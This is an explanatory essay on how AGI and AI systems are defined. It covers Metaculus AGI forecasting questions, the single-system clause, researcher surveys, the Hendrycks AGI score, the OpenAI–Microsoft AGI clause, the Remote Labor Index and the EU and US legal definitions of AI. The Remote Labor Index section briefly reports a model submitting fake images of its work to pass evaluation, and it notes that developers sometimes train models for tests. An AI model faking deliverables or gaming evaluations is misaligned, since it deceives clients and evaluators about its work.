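Metaculus question 372, on brain emulation, leaves a judge to decide what counts as human-level intelligence. Two other questions on the site replace most of that judgement with tests. In question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when somebody would publicly announce a system that passes four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. Seven months later, Barnett (2020) posted question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, whose four tests are harder but within reach of at least some people.

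Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) contains an early version of question 3479, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* contains an early version of question 5121. The table gives the pass marks from those versions and the position in December 2026.

| Question | Test and pass mark | Has AI passed? | Does the test still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
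| 3479 | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Only in shorter tests | No, the last contest was in 2019 |
| 3479 | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Yes | Yes, but developers rarely report it |
| 3479 | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, read from images | Yes | Only as old papers |
| 3479 | All 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | No public demonstration | Yes |
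| 5121 | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No public demonstration | It never had a regular organiser |
| 5121 | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No public demonstration | Yes, since an equivalent will do |
| 5121 | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on the MMLU question set | Average yes, every subject doubtful | Yes, but it no longer separates the best models |
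| 5121 | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming set, at the first attempt | Probably could, but no qualifying score is public | Yes, but developers rarely report it |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

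### How fixed tests age

In the Loebner Prize, judges chatted with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Nobody ever won the silver medal, and the last contest took place a few months before question 3479 opened. The question can still resolve because it accepts any test of the same type. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute text conversations in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but somebody would have to rule on whether five minutes is long enough.

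American students have also taken a digital version of the SAT since 2024, so the question now depends on old exam papers. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics in 2023, above the 2016 75th-percentile score of 600. An early version of the question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Outsiders could not have checked this, because developers seldom publish their training data, and the question later dropped the limit.

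The best models passed 90 per cent on average on MMLU some time ago, but the forecasting question also requires 75 per cent in every subject. When Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024, they found errors in 57 per cent of those on virology. A model that knows virology well will often disagree with the official answers and may therefore score below 75 per cent.

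*Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game, is the main remaining obstacle for question 3479. A player scores only after long chains of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. Specialised programs such as Uber's Go-Explore have explored all 24 rooms, but they needed far more than the 100 hours of play allowed and could not answer mathematics exam questions. A current language model might explore all the rooms within the limit, but AI companies have little reason to test this, since few customers need a model that can play the game.

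One system must pass all four tests, so the answer to the question is the date it passes the last one. If AI met three of the conditions in 2023 and the fourth in 2028, the answer would be 2028. A trader on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which is tied to question 3479, bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system requirement.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the median forecast for question 3479 fell from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. The median rose again as that date approached, and was October 2027 in October 2025. It was June 2028 in a copy of the page from June 2026, and September 2027 later in 2026. Neither question had resolved by then.

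Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the median for question 5121, the harder one, moved earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030, so forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI in general. The median for question 3479 moved by only six weeks over the same period. Uncertainty about when anyone will run the missing test would explain the difference, although the easier question also had less room to move.

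Both questions can resolve without a system taking every test. A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system would pass can be enough, and question 5121 can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two experts he chooses. If they voted that a system qualified before it had attempted the model car test, the listed tests would be guidance for the panel rather than requirements.

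A list of criteria can also be too easy to meet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether it will seem absurd to use the term AGI for the system that resolves question 5121. Its rough test is whether anything fundamental would stop the system from running a company or developing medicines. The market stood at 76 per cent, but with only seven traders.

The Forecasting Research Institute made its own list of tests for a 2022 tournament. It took three tests from question 5121, left out the model car test and added the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reported a median date of 2060 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 2046 among experts. Metaculus' median for question 3479 was 2028 on the day the tournament closed. The tournament's list and question 3479 both included *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the gap came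 from the other tests and from who was forecasting.

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, a criterion that involves no tests. Superforecasters put it at 20.5 per cent by 2050 and experts at 45.5 per cent. This criterion cannot saturate or become unavailable, as a test can, but the forecast then depends partly on one philosopher's standards.

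### The single-system clause

Both questions require a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while it plays a game or builds a model. The system must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" specialised for such tasks. This adds an architectural condition to a capability-based definition, so a system could pass every test and still not qualify because of how it is built.

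The clause has a sensible purpose, because four tests are a small sample of what a general system should be able to do. A single system that passes all four without special preparation can probably do other things as well, whereas passing them with a separate program built for each gives no reason to expect success on a fifth.

In 2020 the typical AI product was a single model, and the distinction was fairly clear. Many current products are agents: language models that carry out a task over many steps and call on other software along the way. A model that uses a calculator or runs its own code should count as unified, since these tools serve many purposes and people use them too. An agent that passes each video game to a network trained only on that game should not. Most real cases lie somewhere between these two:

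- An agent might respond to *Montezuma's Revenge* by writing and training a small game-playing network of its own. The network is specialised, but the general system made it, which is arguably a better sign of generality than playing the game directly. The hours that the network spends playing would presumably count towards the limit of 100.
- A developer might run several copies of one model, with one doing the work and another criticising it. The copies have different roles but the same abilities, so they are hardly "specialized" in the sense of the clause.
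- A robot might combine a language model that plans the assembly of the Ferrari with a separate network that controls its hands. Question 5121 lets the system have "appropriate actuators", and a judge could treat the second network as part of the hands or as a specialised sub-system.
- A product might send each request to one of several models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as "a unified system" even though it included a router of this kind.

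Asking the system to explain itself does not settle these cases, because a coordinating model can read the log of what its sub-systems did and describe it fluently. Inspecting the system's internals would help more, but outsiders cannot do that with a private model, just as they cannot inspect the designs at issue in the wager on transformers.

A drafter could pursue the same aim without a condition on architecture by having the judge keep some of the tests secret until the day of testing, or draw them at random from a large pool. A system made of parts built for known tests would then fail the tests it wasn't built for, and nobody would have to decide what "unified" means. But somebody would have to write and guard the tests, which would be hard to do for a question that stays open until 2199.

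### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

Small differences in how a capability is worded can greatly change forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both set aside jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage.

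| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

If machines can do every task, and an occupation consists of tasks, then machines can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the survey's forecast for it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected full automation far later than high-level machine intelligence, giving it an even chance within 122 years.

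Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause, but offered several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

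The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted, so the method of analysis did not cause it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published those answers. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50 per cent chance of success gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those asked for the chance of success within 20 years gave a median of 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations.

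Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a median date of 2073. He also found that others had reported the result for tasks much more widely than the one for occupations. Many readers will therefore know 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI without knowing that the nearly synonymous question about occupations gave 2116. That 69-year gap is about five times the 13 years by which the date for tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

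These answers are now three years old, and no newer round has replaced them. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In January 2026, the blog of her organisation, AI Impacts, listed no post with those results.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives each system a score from 0 to 100 per cent rather than a pass or a fail. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, using a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues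 adapted ten of the abilities in the theory and gave each a weight of 10 per cent.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
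| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. Memory retrieval, for instance, has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for accuracy. Neither got any points for memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling what the user discussed yesterday or applying a format agreed earlier in the week.

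The score should stay useful for longer than the Metaculus lists, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify types of task, with examples, and let assessors use the best tests available at the time. If one benchmark saturates or has a faulty answer key, an assessor can use another. The score is less precise, though, because two assessors may choose different tests and arrive at different scores. Someone also has to make new assessments, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures from the 2025 paper.

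Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights, which give speed and memory storage ten points each. A system that scores nothing on memory storage could still reach 90 per cent overall. Reynolds doubted that a system unable to retain new information could be generally intelligent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the arithmetic mean for letting strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would not allow this. But it is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite the large improvement between them. The arithmetic mean is better for tracking progress, but some penalty for weak areas is better for deciding whether a system is general.

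A high pass mark imposes much of that penalty. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system as AGI only if it scores above 95 per cent. Such a system must lose fewer than five points in total, so it must earn more than half the available points for every ability. The threshold therefore addresses the objection about memory without changing any weights.

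The score leaves out some abilities. The standard list for the underlying theory of human intelligence has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six that are physical or sensory because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". A system with a perfect score might therefore be unable to assemble the model Ferrari. They also state that they measure human-level ability and do not directly predict automation. The theory groups abilities based on differences among people, so a machine's abilities may not group in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering yesterday's conversation, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

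Memory also raises the problem of the single-system clause again. Reynolds says many models "fake persistence" with very long inputs or an external store that they search. An assistant that looks up its notes from last week may answer as well as one that remembers. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the assessor is scoring the answer or how the system produced it.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

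Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. For several years, their agreements provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so those rights depended on how AGI was defined. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced how the wording changed.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition names no technique, and it comes closer than the AGI score to what investors care about. But "most" could refer to the number of jobs, hours worked or wages earned, and these measures give different answers. The set of valuable work also changes as machines take over tasks, because people no longer earn a salary for a task that software does for pennies.

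In 2023 the companies adopted a more concrete definition. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits are measurable, but they are a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company could earn that much from a popular chatbot and advertising, or it could build a system that does every job and earn little because competitors sell the same thing cheaply. And because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, the parties could still have argued over a forecast of earnings.

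They also had opposite interests in the answer. OpenAI would have gained from a low bar and Microsoft from a high one. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described what would depend on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
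- Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI.

Under the same agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft's engineers could check these thresholds before a training run, which they could not do with the test for AGI.

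The panel never had to rule. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. In July, Malik (2026) was still describing revised terms under which Microsoft would give up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

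Dates and a cap on payments are much easier to enforce than any definition of AGI. The parties could switch to them because they mainly needed to know how long certain rights would last, which a date specifies directly. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will outperform people still needs a definition, because the date is what they are trying to predict.

### Measuring paid work

The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" is easier to test with a collection of real jobs. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and the data company Scale AI assembled one for the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025. The Chinese outlet 新智元 described the method in *AI打工大排行* ("The big ranking of AI at work", 2026). The index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects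 were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
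|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

Some of the increase comes from how evaluators set up the agents. In the July round, one agent did the work while another, acting as a demanding client, checked the files and sent the work back until it approved it or the money ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's developer charges more for its use. The rate therefore depends on the model, its tools and its budget together. This combined rate is what matters to an employer, but a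 definition that uses it to classify models can put the same model on either side of a threshold, depending on the tools and budget.

Marking the work is expensive because a general measure of work needs people who know each trade, while a government test of one dangerous capability can rely on a small group of specialists. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges that it had calibrated on older models, but 新智元 reported that the judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

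The index doesn't define AGI, because nobody has set the rate at which a system would qualify. A drafter might choose 50 per cent to represent "most" work, and the best system could soon reach that. But the index includes only projects that a freelancer can deliver as files. Nursing, plumbing and managing a team are economically valuable too, and a result for remote freelance work is weak evidence of how well a system would do them.

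Ongoing office work seems to be harder for AI models than self-contained projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. Hong and colleagues think models do better on ordinary benchmarks because these favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, met the standard for an employee.

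## The EU and US definitions of an AI system

When the European Union began drafting its AI Act, it defined an AI system by how developers build it, whereas most definitions of AGI specify what a system can do. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and does not restrict most others. Apart from separate rules for general-purpose AI models, it applies only to an "AI system", so its duties do not cover a program outside that definition, however much harm the program does.

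### The 2021 list of techniques

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to define an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" in an annex. The software also had to be able to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

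- Machine learning, including deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from specialists.
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Bayesian estimation revises a probability as evidence comes in. Search and optimisation methods look for the best of many options, as a route planner does.

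The Commission called this definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", even though it relied on a list of techniques in an annex. It reasoned that the part about outputs would not become outdated, while the annex would let a company check whether its technique was covered. The Commission could add new techniques by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without reopening the whole law.

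But the Commission could add only techniques with characteristics "similar to the techniques and approaches listed therein". A technique closely related to deep learning would have qualified. A future-proof definition matters most for wholly new techniques, and to add one of those, the Commission would have had to argue that it resembled a listed technique or ask for new legislation. However, the entry "statistical approaches" was so broad that it would have covered most new techniques anyway.

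### Too much software or too little

Member states disliked the definition's breadth. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a table of comments from 17 governments. Austria wrote that the definition would classify "almost any modern software code as an AI application". Estonia thought it covered every product based on data analytics "and even much that is considered just IT". Belgium pointed out that medical trials use statistical approaches, though few people would call such trials AI. Czechia wanted to remove simple statistical methods such as regression, Poland asked for much the same, and Slovakia doubted that any true AI system relied on the annex's last entry alone.

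Portugal found the definition circular because it defined AI as whatever used a technique in the annex, and the annex was described as a list of AI techniques. The Commission was supposed to keep the list up to date through delegated acts, but Denmark asked whether it could lawfully rewrite the definition this way. The EU treaties let delegated acts change only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and this definition decides who has to obey it, so the power was legally doubtful.

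Slovakia also worried about the words "developed with", since a developer might use a listed technique only as an aid. It wanted the definition to account for what the finished software contains. This matters more now than in 2021. Read literally, the proposal would cover a payroll program that a language model helped to write, even if the program contains no machine learning.

AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, feared that the governments would cut too much. AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, an article from November 2021, describes two systems that had already done harm:

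- Austria's employment agency scored job seekers to decide who could get training. The score used about a dozen variables, including gender, age and nationality, and it discriminated against women.
- France's welfare agency calculated benefits with millions of lines of old code, which could create debts that recipients did not really owe.

A Commission spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that the Austrian system fell under the definition because its weights came from a statistical regression on past data, not from a human. The French code applied rules that people had written, so by the same reasoning it would not be covered. AlgorithmWatch thought that a compromise text covering only "learning systems" would exclude even the Austrian score. That is debatable, since fitting weights to past data is a kind of learning.

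Missing a harmful program is a worse error than including a harmless one, which favours a broad definition. No later provision of the Act can cover a program that the definition leaves out, whereas the owner of a harmless program that it includes has no duties unless somebody uses the program for a regulated purpose. The Netherlands worried that the high-risk areas were broad too, so simple programs with little risk would fall within both the definition and those areas, and small firms would bear the expense. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, cites estimates of compliance costs from about €5,000 to €400,000, though he notes that their precision is controversial.

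A narrow list is also easier to evade. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that companies might switch to expert systems if only machine learning counted. The original annex covered so many techniques that companies would have had almost no alternatives.

### From the annex to "infers"

The Council, where the member states negotiate, narrowed the text in stages. In July 2022 its Czech presidency proposed ending the Commission's power to change the definition by delegated act, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The Commission would keep a lesser power to "specify and update" the techniques.

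In December the governments agreed on a common position, summarised in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The position dropped the annex and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from "simpler software systems". But Trincado Castán found that the missing statistical methods reappeared in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, which gave logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of the two remaining approaches. The Council's position also introduced the wording that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives.

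The European Parliament went further in June 2023 by naming no technique. It borrowed from the 2019 definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Parliament changed "human-defined" objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones. For a self-driving car, reaching the destination is an explicit objective, and not hitting pedestrians on the way is an implicit one.

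Parliament's wording would still apply if AI techniques changed, as would Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But Parliament's wording excluded very little, because autonomy was almost its only criterion. An ordinary thermostat also makes decisions that affect a physical environment without human involvement.

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly using wording from drafts of the EU's AI Act. Trincado Castán traces the idea of inference to the Council's draft, implicit objectives to Parliament's, and "content" as a type of output to the Commission's. EU negotiators agreed on the Act a month later, and its final definition closely follows the OECD's revision.

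Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" whose designers meant it to work with some autonomy, though the amount can vary. The system may adapt after deployment, but need not. It must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the physical world or a virtual one.

| Text | What it covers | Techniques it names | Must the system infer? |
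|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based systems | None | No |
| Commission, April 2021 | Software | Machine learning; logic and knowledge; statistics, search and optimisation | No |
| Council, December 2022 | Systems | Machine learning; logic and knowledge | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Machine-based systems | None | No |
| OECD, November 2023 | Machine-based systems | None | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Machine-based systems | None | Yes |

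The change from "software" to "machine-based system" addressed a concern raised by Spain, which wanted the definition to allow for neuromorphic hardware. The Commission now reads "machine" broadly enough to include biological systems that compute.

### How technique came back

A thermostat has autonomy and a spreadsheet produces outputs, so the Act's definition distinguishes AI from other software mostly by the word "infers". Recital 12 explains the word by naming the techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council had put the same two in its definition.

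The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and formally adopted in July, make the definition depend on this list, although the definition itself names no technique. The European Commission interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build the system. It says the system must derive its outputs "through AI techniques enabling inferencing", meaning the two groups of techniques in the recital.

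The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission can revise them without asking Parliament or the member states. The Commission promised to update them as new cases arise when it announced their release in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. This power is more flexible than the power to amend the annex, which the governments had taken away, but it has much less legal force. A wholly new technique might still qualify, because the recital only says that the techniques "include" the two groups.

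The Commission also described four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer in a narrow way:

- Systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. One example is a machine-learning model that approximates cloud formation inside a physics-based weather simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as a database query or a dashboard of sales figures.
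- Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead through the possible moves on the assumption that each side will play its best.
- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

These exclusions don't fit the list of AI techniques very well. The Commission counts search methods among the logic-based techniques but excludes minimax, which is a search method. It treats long and settled use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, but it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which date from the 1970s, as AI. The exclusion for simple prediction is a test of capability, although the rest of the definition is based on technique. It excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, so it would exclude a large neural network that forecasts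 no better than an average.

The Commission wrote that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that whether a system qualifies depends on its "specific architecture and functionality". The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that businesses had not got the legal certainty they hoped for.

### A credit score by logistic regression

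Suppose a bank estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old, adds up a few weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

z = −2 + 0.9 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with no missed payments and five years in the job gets z = −2.5, or a probability of about 8 per cent. With three missed payments and two years in the job, z is 0.5 and the probability is 62 per cent. A computer, not a person at the bank, finds the values −2, 0.9 and −0.1 that best fit thousands of past loans, each labelled to show whether the borrower repaid.

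The bank's loan model looks like an AI system under Article 3(1). It runs on a machine, produces a prediction without anyone controlling the result, and affects whether a person gets a loan. The bank built it by supervised learning, which the European Commission lists as an AI technique. One of the Commission's examples is fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. The Council's 2022 recitals treated logistic regression as in scope, and the spokesperson who discussed the Austrian job score in effect did too.

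However, the Commission's first exclusion names "linear or logistic regression methods" and adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Grammatically, the exclusion covers systems that improve or approximate regression, and a credit score does neither. But "those models" seems to refer to regression itself, so a bank could quote the passage to argue that its credit score is excluded.

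The case for including logistic regression is stronger. The guidelines elsewhere define basic data processing as processing without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, and fitting weights to thousands of loans is plainly modelling. A neural network with a single layer and one output can also use exactly the formula above, so counting neural networks as AI but excluding logistic regression would require choosing the number of layers at which AI begins. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

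The EU AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If a bank's scoring model is an AI system, the Act requires risk management, checks on the training data, documentation and human oversight. If it is not, the bank has none of these duties, while a rival that uses a deep network has all of them, even if both banks turn down the same people.

The Austrian job score was a regression with a readable list of weights, and it still discriminated against women. This weakens the argument that a model with three weights should be treated differently from a deep network because anyone can inspect the weights, while a deep network is hard to explain.

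### Two American definitions

At the start of 2021, Congress put a version of the OECD's 2019 definition into law, in the U.S. Code's chapter on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A second sentence adds that AI systems perceive those environments, turn what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to suggest options. The definition does not require any particular technique. The same section defines machine learning separately, as an "application of artificial intelligence".

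A longer OECD wording, which Portugal quoted in its comments to the Council of the EU, allowed the analysis to be done automatically "or manually", but the American text lacks those two words. If the second sentence of the American text is a condition and not just a description, the US definition may exclude an expert system whose programmers wrote its model by hand, though the EU definition would include it.

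The bank's credit score fairly clearly meets the American definition, since the computer fits the model automatically and the prediction affects a real decision. But the chapter organises federal research and education programmes and does not regulate lenders, so meeting the definition doesn't affect the bank, and a broad definition does little harm in a law of this kind.

An earlier statute, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, takes a different form. Section 238(g) gives five descriptions of AI for a programme at the Department of Defense, and a system needs to fit only one:

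- It performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from experience.
- It solves tasks that require human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities.
- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human, "including cognitive architectures and neural networks".
- It is a set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task.
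- Its designers meant it to act rationally, as a software agent or robot that achieves goals.

The defence act's list mixes capabilities with architectures, as the Commission's 2021 proposal did, but joins them with "or" where the Commission used "and". Under the proposal, a system built with an unlisted technique was not AI, whatever it could do. Under the defence act, the same system can still qualify by its abilities, so the named architectures cannot make the definition too narrow as technology changes. But a tiny neural network that reads postcodes arguably qualifies too, which may make the definition too broad. The examples are also a little dated, since a drafter today would probably not name cognitive architectures first, though they were a popular choice in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

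An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition of AI stayed the same. A federal document can therefore call a spam filter "Super Intelligence", which is nothing like what Bostrom meant by the word. A forecasting question that resolves when the US government announces superintelligence would need a clause to exclude this usage.

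## The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model

The AI Act has separate rules for the models inside AI systems. A model becomes a system when a developer adds components such as a user interface. Anyone who places a "general-purpose AI model" on the EU market must document it, share information with the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Small companies train models too, so many developers have to work out whether the term covers theirs.

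### Conditions and examples in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act defines the term in a single sentence, whose parts have different functions.

| Part of the definition | Function |
|---|---|
| It is "an AI model" | Condition, though the Act never defines "AI model" |
| "including where" its developer trained it on much data "using self-supervision at scale" | Example |
| It "displays significant generality" | Condition |
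| It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Condition |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Clarification: the form of release makes no difference |
| Developers can integrate it into a variety of other systems or applications | Condition |
| It is not a model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market | Exception |

The words "including where" make self-supervised training an example rather than a requirement. A general and competent model therefore qualifies even if its developer trained it another way. Training on a large amount of data does not make a narrow model qualify. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, since it calls for a definition based on "key functional characteristics" and lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods.

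The definition mentions self-supervised training only as an example, but this is easy to mistake for a condition. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, divides the definition into four elements, none of which concerns training. Yet the editors' note at the front of the study quotes the definition without "including where", an omission that would limit it to self-supervised models.

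The exception for research does not cover every model that a company keeps in-house. The European Commission treats a model used only internally as placed on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to models they never release.

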